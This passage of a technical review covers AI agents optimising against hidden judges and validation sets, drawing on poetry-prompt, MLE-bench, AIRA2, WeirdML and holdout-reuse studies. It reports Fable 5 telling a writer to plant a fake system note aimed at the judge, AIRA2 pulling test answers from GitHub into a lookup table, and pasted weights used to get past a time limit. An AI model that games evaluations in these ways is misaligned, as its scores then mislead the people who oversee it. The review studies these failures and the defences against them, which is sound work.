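| Calibrating the judge's scale | 6–9 | 42 | 3.9–4.6 |
| Feature mining | 10–12 | 32 | 3.7–4.4 |
| Accumulating positive features | 13–26 | 206 | 4.7–6.5 |
| Counter-tests | 27–29 | 36 | 3.4–5.2 |
| Validating and stopping | 30–36 | 120 | 5.7–6.7 |

The agent first asked for the work of a skilled poet, which scored 3.3. Contemporary free verse scored 3.0, the style of literary magazines 3.25 and traditional formal verse 3.4. High Romantic verse scored 4.1, a useful clue because the Romantic poets admired Milton.

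The next two phases barely raised the score. Most of the improvement came in calls 13 to 19, when the agent combined features that seemed to help and the batch mean rose from 4.7 to 6.5. The mean fell as low as 3.4 in the counter-tests. In those tests the agent was probably removing or reversing features to check whether they mattered, since the researchers say the run included ablations.

The final prompt scored 6.19 on the new topics, closing 91% of the gap between the blind mean and the rubric-visible mean. If the blind mean was about 3.3, like the score of the agent's first prompt, the rubric-visible mean was about 6.5.

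Fable 5's estimate of its own performance was also fairly accurate. The 120 poems in the last phase averaged 6.29, close to the final score. Its best single batch averaged 6.67, so relying on that batch would have overstated the result by half a mark, a small example of the optimizer's curse.

### Labels left unused

The agent used 478 labels in its 36 calls and stopped with more than half its budget left. Opus 4.6 usually used most of a budget this size. With larger budgets, agents used more labels in total but left a larger share unused.

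The unused labels could have made the last comparisons more reliable. Suppose the scores of poems from one prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks. The difference between the average scores of two batches of 15 then has a standard error of 0.55 marks, so the agent can't tell a prompt that averages 6.2 from one that averages 6.5. Splitting the 522 unused labels between two finalists would cut the standard error to 0.13.

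Simple changes to the prompt or scaffold roughly doubled agents' performance in follow-up experiments, according to posts by the study's lead author collected by the link site Backlist. One change was to tell the agent that the task was learnable and that a good prompt could score around 9. With a budget of 1,000 labels, this raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 13% to 41%. Part of the gain may come from the hint about the hidden evaluator's scale, which an agent would normally have to discover.

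### Rankings that change with the budget

Fable 5 beat the other three models at the smaller label budgets, but it stopped improving at the largest budget, 10,000 labels, where it performed about as well as Opus 4.6. Testing at only one budget would therefore give an incomplete comparison of the two models.

The plateau seems more likely to come from agents stopping early than from a limit of the task, because the follow-up changes raised Opus 4.6 well above its original score even with 10,000 labels. An agent that stops after 478 labels gains nothing from having a budget of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The score at a large budget therefore measures persistence as well as the ability to learn from each label. The two need different remedies, since a scaffold can more easily make an agent continue than give it better hypotheses.

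The choice of judge may also have affected the ranking. Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the ranked models, which may have helped it predict how the judge would interpret a rubric. Repeating the experiment with a judge from another developer would test this.

Many benchmarks use a single evaluation budget. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), from Scale Labs, gives models a fixed budget for improving another agent's scaffold and compares five models over 111 runs. Its ranking might not hold at another budget, so evaluators should report scores at several budgets, along with the number of labels each agent used. The scores at low budgets will matter most to someone who pays human experts for every label.

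### Hypotheses instead of a copy

Girit and colleagues describe agents that tested hypotheses about the judge, but report none that built an explicit copy of it. The agents compared high-scoring and low-scoring poems, guessed which features mattered and changed one feature at a time. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did this more systematically than GPT-5.5. The closest thing to a private harness in the Milton run was a set of statistical checks on the features of scored poems.

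An explicit copy of the judge would be a scoring script, or a language model with a guessed rubric, that predicts the judge's score for a new poem. The agent could check the copy against poems the judge had already scored, then use it to compare thousands of new poems without using any labels. But an agent that leaves half its labels unused has little reason to build a copy, because it can have the real judge score its poems. A copy would be more useful if the agent were limited to 50 labels.

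According to the lead author's posts on Backlist, Fable 5 also acted on the hypothesis that the judge might be open to influence, and told the poem writer to insert a fake system note addressed to the evaluator. This is both prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in the text it processes) and evaluation gaming. The author saw no other model try it.

### What happens when a copy is optimised too hard

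AI companies have long trained language models using reward models, which learn to imitate human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to update the language model itself.

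The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. The gain in gold score, *R*, followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

In both curves, *α* determines how much optimisation helps at first, and *β* determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

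For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve shows the number of candidates beyond which the gain starts to fall. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of 150 gains 1.00 and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

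If the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example of choosing among trained models, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true score. For the true score to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the answers. For example, a proxy may overrate long answers, so a hard enough search finds answers that are long and bad.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. That threshold probably doesn't apply to an agent copying a poetry judge, because a modern language model has already learned a lot about poetry from its training and only has to learn this judge's preferences.

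### Newer copies have the same problem

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied a task close to Fulcrum's. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert judge. When they trained Qwen on its own scores, which it gave using the expert's grading prompt, the expert's scores rose, then started to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even when they stopped near the peak, this training achieved only 8% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

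Rubrics based on the expert's written feedback raised this to 35%, using about 3,000 expert judgements. Fine-tuning the copy on the expert's full written assessments, and collecting new ones as the stories changed, reached about 80% with up to 20 times fewer judgements than direct training. A copy trained only on the numbers broke down within 200 steps after every update. Fulcrum's agents also got scores without explanations, so a copy built from them might be just as fragile.

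Ye and Benton also tried using hundreds to thousands of expert judgements to improve the prompt instead of training the model, but this brought no gain on the stories. That result doesn't contradict Fable 5's 91%, because the two were measured against different targets. Fable 5 was compared with a prompt written with access to the rubric, while Qwen was compared with a model trained on around 100,000 expert scores.

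Even with a detailed rubric, a model's true score can fall while its rubric score rises. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score used for training climbed to 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy for the judge and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. If *K* is large enough not to be the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises √log *M* by only 15%. The formula fit their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, although a plain log *M* fit almost as well for the smallest proxy.

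The theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance. An agent like Fable 5 chooses each batch after seeing the last one, which could make its labels more informative. It can also use them where the copy's accuracy matters most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average accuracy, because optimisation selects those answers. In the Milton run, only 120 of the 478 labels went to batches that averaged more than 6 marks. A copy trained on all 478 would have learned mostly from weaker poems, so the agent would have benefited from using some of its unused labels to check the poems the copy scored highest.

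## Machine-learning competitions without test feedback

An agent on MLE-bench never sees a score from the hidden evaluator, whereas Fulcrum's agents could ask the hidden judge for thousands of scores. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 offline tasks adapted from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model. The agent gets a description and labelled training data, and has up to 24 hours to train models and predict the hidden test labels.

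Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the researchers made a new test set, usually from 10% of the original training data. They compared the agent's score with the human leaderboard and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams entered, or the top 40% if fewer than 250 did.

Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. An MLE-bench agent can check only whether its file has a valid format, so it has to build its own test harness from a validation split of the training data. It compares its models on that split and chooses one submission.

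Choosing badly among attempts can undo earlier progress. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and, after every hour, graded the attempt the scaffold had picked as its best so far. The number of medals sometimes fell because the scaffold had replaced a better attempt with a worse one.

### How a validation split misleads

One cause is leakage, where information about the validation labels gets into training. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and the agent has 50 rows with 5,000 columns of random numbers. It picks the 100 columns that best match the labels across all 50 rows, and only then splits the data. A model built on those columns will look very accurate on the validation rows, even though random numbers can't predict coin flips. The agent should have split the data first and picked the columns using only the training rows.

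The test labels can leak too, which raises the hidden score as well as the proxy score. In one MLE-bench competition, on finding structures in kidney images, the preparation script copied the correct outlines for the test images into the agent's folder. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed this leak and two similar ones, and repaired a fourth competition that lacked data the agent needed. They used the repaired versions to compare published scaffolds, but the experiments on search methods below used the originals.

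A split can also follow the wrong rule, as in the earlier example of patients from the same hospital. Similarly, if the hidden data are next month's sales, a validation set of random past days is too easy, because the model was trained on the days on either side of each one. The last month of the training data would be a better validation set.

Sometimes the data split is fine but the scoring code is wrong. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether it was a tie. The metric was log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and about 1.10 for a model that gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance. The agent stored the correct outcomes as names but set the scoring function to match against the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions,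 so an unremarkable model got a perfect proxy score.

The remaining causes are noise and reuse. An agent that uses the same split to guide its search and to pick the winner tends to overrate the winner, as in the earlier calculation with 20 equally good models. A session log from Brilliantov and colleagues illustrates the noise. In a competition to find the words in a tweet that express its sentiment, the agent used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. The table compares two versions of the agent's program.

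| Part scored | Earlier version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7223 | 0.7211 | −0.0012 |
| 2 | 0.7123 | 0.7139 | +0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.7237 | 0.7249 | +0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.7169 | 0.7189 | +0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.7245 | 0.7271 | +0.0026 |

The average change is 0.0012, with a standard error of about 0.0007, so the improvement could still be luck. Scoring the two versions on different data would have made the comparison much less reliable. For example, if the earlier version had been scored on part 5 and the new version on part 2, the earlier one would have looked better by 0.0106, more than eight times the measured improvement.

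### One long session compared with fresh starts

This problem may explain the selection gaps that Brilliantov and colleagues measured. They ran several search methods on 29 MLE-bench competitions, giving each run the same model (GLM 5.2), one GPU and 24 hours. In the single-session method, one agent works for the whole 24 hours. It registers each submission with its own validation score, and the scaffold prompts it to continue whenever it stops.

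The other four methods combine shorter attempts, each lasting up to six hours and producing one submission. With independent attempts, the agent starts each one from an empty folder and designs its own validation split. A chain improves the most recent attempt, and greedy search improves the one with the best validation score. UCB1, a standard rule for balancing exploration against exploitation, also favours attempts with good scores but sometimes selects less-explored ones.

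The table gives each method's average percentile (the percentage of human leaderboard entries that scored worse) and 95% confidence intervals for the gap.

| Method | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
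| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

The best candidates from the single session and the independent attempts scored almost the same, at 71.2 and 71.0. But the single session's final submissions scored 5.1 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 9.0), nearly all because it was better at choosing which candidate to submit. Its medal rate was also 11.9 percentage points higher.

A small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent did well, since an agent that makes only one submission has a gap of zero, however bad the submission is. The chain's gap was almost as small as the single session's, but its final submissions were about as good as those from independent attempts, because its best candidates were worse.

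Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that the single session chooses well because its validation scores are comparable. The session reuses the same validation code and split, while independent attempts each make their own, so the scaffold has to rank scores that are not on the same scale. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different splits, not with the number of submissions.

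### Three attempts to close the gap

The researchers tried three remedies on independent attempts, with 12 hours per competition:

- **Strict guidelines.** The prompt tells the agent how to avoid leakage when it validates a model.
- **Shared baseline.** A first attempt builds a simple solution with a carefully designed split, and every later attempt starts from a copy of its files.
- **Hidden validation.** The scaffold sets aside the same part of the training data for every attempt and keeps its labels from the agent.

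| Version | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 (60.3 to 64.6) | 68.0 (66.7 to 69.3) | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict guidelines | 63.7 (59.9 to 67.0) | 67.6 (66.2 to 68.7) | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 (58.9 to 63.8) | 63.3 (61.3 to 65.4) | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |
| Hidden validation | 61.6 (59.7 to 64.4) | 66.0 (63.4 to 68.1) | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |

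The shared baseline narrowed the gap most, by 3.4 points, but it lowered the ceiling by 4.7, so the final submissions were slightly worse. Starting from the same files probably made the attempts more alike. The guidelines gave the best final submissions, but only by 1.2 points, and the intervals overlap heavily. In a separate test, the same guidelines didn't improve individual attempts, so any benefit probably comes from helping the scaffold choose between attempts.

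The hidden-validation result is some evidence against the hypothesis about incomparable splits. Hidden validation puts every candidate on the same split, yet the gap fell by only about one point. If different splits were the main cause, hidden validation should have worked about as well as the shared baseline. The shared baseline may have narrowed the gap mostly by making the candidates similar, since a wrong choice makes little difference when the options are nearly equal.

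Other explanations are possible. The hidden validation set may have been small, which would make its scores noisy, and the intervals are wide enough that the true effect could be larger. Rerunning the same saved programs on one common split would be a cleaner test, because the candidates would vary much less than they do across these four versions.

Hidden validation also leaves less data for training, and someone has to write the code that splits each competition's data properly. Brilliantov and colleagues used MLE-bench's own preparation scripts, which an agent wouldn't have in a real project. They treat the result as an upper limit on what splitting the data in advance can achieve.

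### Moving the scores out of the agent's hands

A fixed, hidden split appears to have helped much more in AIRA2, a research agent from Meta. The work followed up on *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, in which Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found that medal rates were 9 to 13 percentage points higher with oracle selection than with self-selection, because agents were finding medal-winning solutions and not submitting them.

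AIRA2 runs up to eight agents in parallel, each with its own GPU. They improve or combine programs from a shared population, and a separate process scores the results. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the labelled data at random into three parts:

1. The agents train on 80% of the data, with the labels visible.
2. The system scores every new program on another 10%. The agents see the score but not the labels.
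3. The last 10% is for choosing the final submission, and neither the agents nor the search sees those scores.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this with a version in which agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. Both used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs of each. The table shows the average percentile.

| Time | Agents score themselves | External scoring | Difference |
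|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller gains, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, without explaining the difference. The effect is large either way. Without external scoring, another 48 hours on eight GPUs brought no improvement. External scoring produced better results even though it kept 20% of the labelled data out of training.

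A likely reason why external scoring helped AIRA2 more than hidden validation helped Brilliantov's independent attempts is that AIRA2 uses the scores throughout the search. It ranks the *N* programs in its population and picks the program with rank *r* as a parent with a probability proportional to

(*N* − *r* + 1)^(1/*T*)

With the researchers' setting of *T* = 0.2, the exponent is 5. In a population of ten, the top program is chosen as the parent 45% of the time and the second 27%. If the log-loss bug gives a mediocre program a perfect score, nearly half of the search goes into trying to improve that program, though none of its descendants can score higher. Independent attempts don't build on each other, so a wrong score can affect only the final choice among them.

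### Overfitting or noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noise from inconsistent scoring caused most of the gap Toledo and colleagues found, which had looked like overfitting to the validation set. If agents were overfitting to the search data, they reason, choosing by the search score should give worse test results as the search continues, but the results kept improving for 72 hours. Choosing by the untouched final 10% was only marginally better than choosing by the search score. The remaining gap to oracle selection was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and a little less at 72.

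The timing supports them. Overfitting through reuse should build up as an agent tries more solutions, but agents that scored themselves were already 16.5 points behind after three hours. However, "noise" is an imprecise word for all of this, because the log-loss bug is a bias that favours one candidate.

External scoring both made the split consistent and hid the validation labels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of inconsistent scoring from those of overfitting. The agents might have overfitted to labels they could read, for instance by training on the validation rows. Fixing the split while leaving its labels visible would separate the two.

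Brilliantov and colleagues' single session comes close to that experiment. For 24 hours, the agent could read every validation label and kept reusing the same validation code, yet its gap was only 1.9 points. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that inconsistent scoring did more damage than memorisation, at least over about a day of search. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why repeated use of one validation set does so little harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

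Hiding the labels doesn't stop an agent from finding them elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. When the researchers read its code, they found problems with five of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. A score-based check can't detect this kind of evaluation gaming, because the validation and test scores are both excellent.

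### The skill of choosing

Because MLE-bench gives no scores, it partly measures how well a system chooses among its own candidates. Brilliantov and colleagues compared the single-session agent, which they call Malena, with published scaffolds on 30 competitions. The table gives medal rates with the model Kimi K3.

| Scaffold | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
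| Malena | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 61.1% | 1.1 |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 53.3% | 1.1 |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 |

MLEvolve ranks last when each system picks its own submission and second when submissions are chosen by test score. It runs a tree search over many separate programs. A language model reads each program's validation score from its printed output, and MLEvolve submits the program with the highest score. In AiScientist, the agent compares candidates using a validation procedure it designed and explains its choice.

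Better models haven't removed the problem. With four different models, MLEvolve's gap ranged from 8.9 to 13.3 points, close to the 9 to 13 that Toledo and colleagues found in 2025. Malena's gap with the same models ranged from 2.5 to 5.6 points. How a system produces and compares its candidates therefore seems to affect the gap more than which model it uses.

Extra candidates don't help much if the system can't tell which is best. On 14 of the harder competitions, running three Malena sessions in parallel raised the best candidate's percentile from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen submission improved by only 1.3 points, well within the noise. When the three agents could message each other, the best candidate's percentile was 68.6 and the chosen submission's was 58.9. The researchers don't explain this gap of almost ten points. The agents may have spread a faulty validation method through their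 messages, but that would need checking.

### The same tasks with and without local testing

MLE-bench agents can always test locally, so the benchmark's results don't show how much local testing helps. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 machine-learning tasks, has versions with and without local testing. In the ordinary version, the model can't run its code before submitting it. The benchmark executes each submission and scores it on hidden test labels. In the agentic version, the model can explore the training data, use a GPU and test its programs before it submits. Both versions allow five submissions per task and count the best one.

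| Model | Without local testing | With local testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% |

The agents rarely beat the best score any model had achieved on a task. They gained mostly by getting close to that score on every task, so they had fewer bad results. The best known scores average 92.3%, which left GPT-5.5 much less room to improve than Opus. Compared with the ordinary version, each attempt cost about five times as much for Opus and twice as much for GPT-5.5.

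The benchmark counts the best of the five submissions, so the gains come from writing better submissions and aren't reduced by agents choosing the wrong one. The gains also include the effect of more computation, because an agent with a GPU can try far more than five models. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the value of testing.

Both models got around the 120-second limit on each submission. They trained a model in advance, converted its weights (the numbers it had learned) into text and pasted them into the submitted program, which then only had to make predictions. Opus did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. The rules allowed it, and the scores stood. Whether it counts as evaluation gaming depends on whether training within two minutes was meant to be part of the task.

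The pasted weights appeared in the runs where agents submitted a file path. In the other runs, where agents had to submit the code as text, Opus still scored 85.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 87.4%. Pasted weights therefore can't account for most of the improvement, but their exact share is uncertain because each model had only one run of each kind.

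## Validation feedback cut to one bit per attempt

AIRA2's external scoring hid the validation labels from the agents but still gave them a full score for every program. Each score reveals a little about the validation rows, so an agent that plans its next model around the last score can gradually fit those rows, even if it never sees them. Statisticians have worked on this problem for over a decade, and one of their remedies is to give the agent less feedback.

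### Why reused data can mislead

A validation set gives an unbiased score for any model chosen without consulting it. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. If an analyst fixes *m* questions in advance, the data needed for accurate answers grows with log *m*. If the analyst adapts the questions along the way and gets plain averages as answers, the data needed can grow in proportion to *m*. In that case, going from 100 questions to 10,000 takes 100 times as much data instead of twice as much.

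A 2015 follow-up by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gives an example with 10,000 training rows, 10,000 holdout rows and 10,000 columns of random numbers. The labels are coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The analyst keeps the columns that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets of rows, then combines them into one classifier. About 500 columns pass by luck. Each alone would be right about 50.6% of the time on the holdout rows, but these small advantages add up, and the combined classifier scored over 63% on those rows.

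The analyst split the data before choosing any columns, which avoided the leak in the earlier coin-flip example, but then made the mistake of using the holdout rows twice, first to choose the columns and then to score the result. Dwork and colleagues prevented this by putting a program between the analyst and the holdout rows. If a result looks about the same on the training and holdout rows, the program only confirms this. Otherwise it returns a figure with random noise added. They also described a version that answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers.

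### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for competition leaderboards, called the Ladder. If a submission's error rate is lower than the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. With a margin of 0.01 and a previous best of 0.20, the Ladder reports 0.20 for a submission with an error rate of 0.195, and 0.18 for one with an error rate of 0.18.

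The Ladder therefore doesn't report small lucky gains, and a contestant can't build on them. An error rate can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so nearly all the replies in a long contest are repeats, which reveal little. For *k* submissions scored on *n* rows, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly with (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). With Kaggle's ordinary scores, a contestant who submits random answers and combines the lucky ones can produce an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*).

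Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest, on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The contestants had barely overfitted, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary contest but doesn't show much benefit.

### How much people overfitted on Kaggle

That contest was typical. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked 120 Kaggle competitions for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had called Kaggle's leaderboards clear evidence in 2014 that reusing test sets leads to it. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part for scores during the contest and a private part for the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part would make public scores better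 than private ones.

The two scores mostly agreed, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. When the best submissions showed signs of overfitting, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had much larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, and the other four had very little test data (one had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people). Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

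Big changes in rank at the end of a contest, which Kaggle users often blame on overfitting, can also come from noise. If hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, a fraction of a point can move a team many places.

People overfit much less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, already using the Ladder. Another explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe, so they can't contain much information about particular test rows. These explanations are easier to test with AI agents than with people, because a researcher can control exactly what an agent sees and start again with one that has no memory.

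### Eight tasks with yes-or-no feedback

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu ran such tests with agents based on Claude Opus. The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. The agent could read the training data, edit the training program and submit models for validation. In one condition it saw each model's full validation score, and in the other it saw only a single bit indicating whether the model had beaten the best one so far. Unlike the Ladder, this one-bit version counts any improvement, however small, and never reveals a score.

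The researchers ran each condition three times per task and compared the models on a held-out set. On all eight tasks, the agents that received one bit of feedback per attempt did as well as or slightly better than the agents that saw full scores. With so few runs, the small advantages may be luck, but a large drop in performance from losing the scores would probably have shown up.

One explanation is that agents mostly choose between very different methods, such as two kinds of neural network, and only need to know which is better. Another is that the one-bit agents replaced the missing scores. They still had all the training data, so they could set aside some rows as a private harness and compute as many scores as they liked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent can manage with only one bit of feedback per attempt.

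The agents that received full scores as feedback didn't visibly overfit either, and their validation and held-out results stayed close throughout. In these runs, the advantage of one-bit feedback was the mathematical guarantee it allowed.

### Counting the possible transcripts

The guarantee limits how far a model's validation accuracy can be from its true accuracy (its accuracy on the whole population that the validation examples came from). Suppose there are 5,000 validation examples, and the agent may submit 50 models and record at most seven improvements.

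If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, the agent's behaviour depends only on the yes-or-no answers it receives, so each possible transcript of answers leads to one particular model. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. For the model that sets the *j*-th improvement, the other *j* − 1 "yes" answers can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 attempts, so the number of possible transcripts, *N*, is the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 attempts out of 49.

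Each of these models is one that the agent would have built after a given list of answers, whatever the validation examples happened to be. An ordinary statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, therefore applies to each. The chance that its validation accuracy is off by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²), where *n* is the number of examples. The union bound says that the chance of at least one such error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which here is *N* times as large. If the researchers accept a failure chance of *δ* for this improvement, the half-width of the interval is

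*ε* = √(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

For 95% confidence across all seven improvements, *δ* is 0.05/7 for each.

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Half-width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The half-width depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models, so it only doubles as that number grows to 14 million. The same argument would be nearly useless if each attempt returned a full score instead of one bit. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 49 scores allow 5,001^49 transcripts, and the half-width would be about 20 points.

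A sharper inequality gives narrower intervals for accuracies far from 50%. On the CIFAR-10 image task, where the agent reached 94%, the half-width after seven improvements falls from 4.7 points to 2.5. Across the five classification tasks, the half-widths were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points. The bound doesn't cover the other three tasks because their scores have no fixed upper limit.

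The researchers had to fix the limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards to fit a convenient transcript would invalidate the bound. Even one bit per attempt leaks some information. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that a worst-case search can use such bits to inflate its score by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of bits divided by the number of examples.

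### When a new best isn't better

A model that gets one more validation example right than the previous best counts as an improvement, even if its true accuracy is slightly lower. The bound limits the error in its measured accuracy but doesn't guarantee that each step is an improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REUSE, a method that replaces the current system only if a candidate passes a statistical test. The search receives only the identity of the winning candidate, if there is one. The test becomes stricter as the number of possible decision histories grows, so that with 95% confidence every replacement in the run is a real improvement.

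REUSE was tested on classifying forest cover in 30 runs of 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. With 2,000 evaluation examples, always accepting the candidate with the largest gain led to about 390 replacements, 75 of which brought no improvement on a large held-out set. REUSE made about 96 replacements, all of them real improvements.

However, the final systems were almost equally good, gaining 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE, so the false improvements must have been small or soon corrected. REUSE didn't produce a better final system here, but it is more useful to an auditor who needs to know whether each reported improvement was real.

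### Reproducing a model from 32 tokens

To test whether successful methods are simple, Bertran, Roth and Wu compressed the methods of agents that had seen full scores. For each checkpoint, meaning each point where an agent set a new best score, another agent read the log and summarised the method in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then got the summary and the training data, but no validation data or original code. If it matched the original result, the method didn't depend on detailed knowledge of the validation rows, because 32 tokens can't hold much of it.

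The fresh agents succeeded on 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on image tasks, where the summaries left out too much detail. Doubling the summaries to 64 tokens gave the same total. The researchers also tried shorter summaries for the language model. Performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the summary no longer included choices such as the batch size.

These summaries rely on what the fresh agent already knows. The summary for the sentiment task, for example, names a standard pretrained model and gives a few settings. To check how much the summaries contributed, the researchers gave agents a blank summary on six tasks. These agents did about as well as the original agent did on its first attempt.

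The pass mark is lenient, though, because a fresh agent passes if its validation result is no more than 5% worse than the original in relative terms. On the sentiment task, a one-bit agent reached 94.3%, and 5% below that is 89.5%. Agents with blank summaries averaged 91.1% on the held-out set, so a blank summary would probably pass. The figures for the census task are similar, and the two tasks account for eight of the 38 successes. Success on the gene-expression task is more convincing, since agents with blank summaries averaged 61.8% and the one-bit agent reached 74.9%.

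### Making agents overfit on purpose

A short summary shouldn't be able to reproduce a high score that comes from memorised validation rows. To test this, the researchers told agents to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and let them read the validation examples and labels. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

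The agents soon started training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents then tried to reproduce every checkpoint from a 128-token summary, and the researchers flagged a checkpoint if the fresh agent fell more than 5% short.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
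| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, or 9%. False alarms matter more where overfitting is rare. If 5% of checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only 36% of flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to check whether the code trained on validation data, but it doesn't prove that it did.

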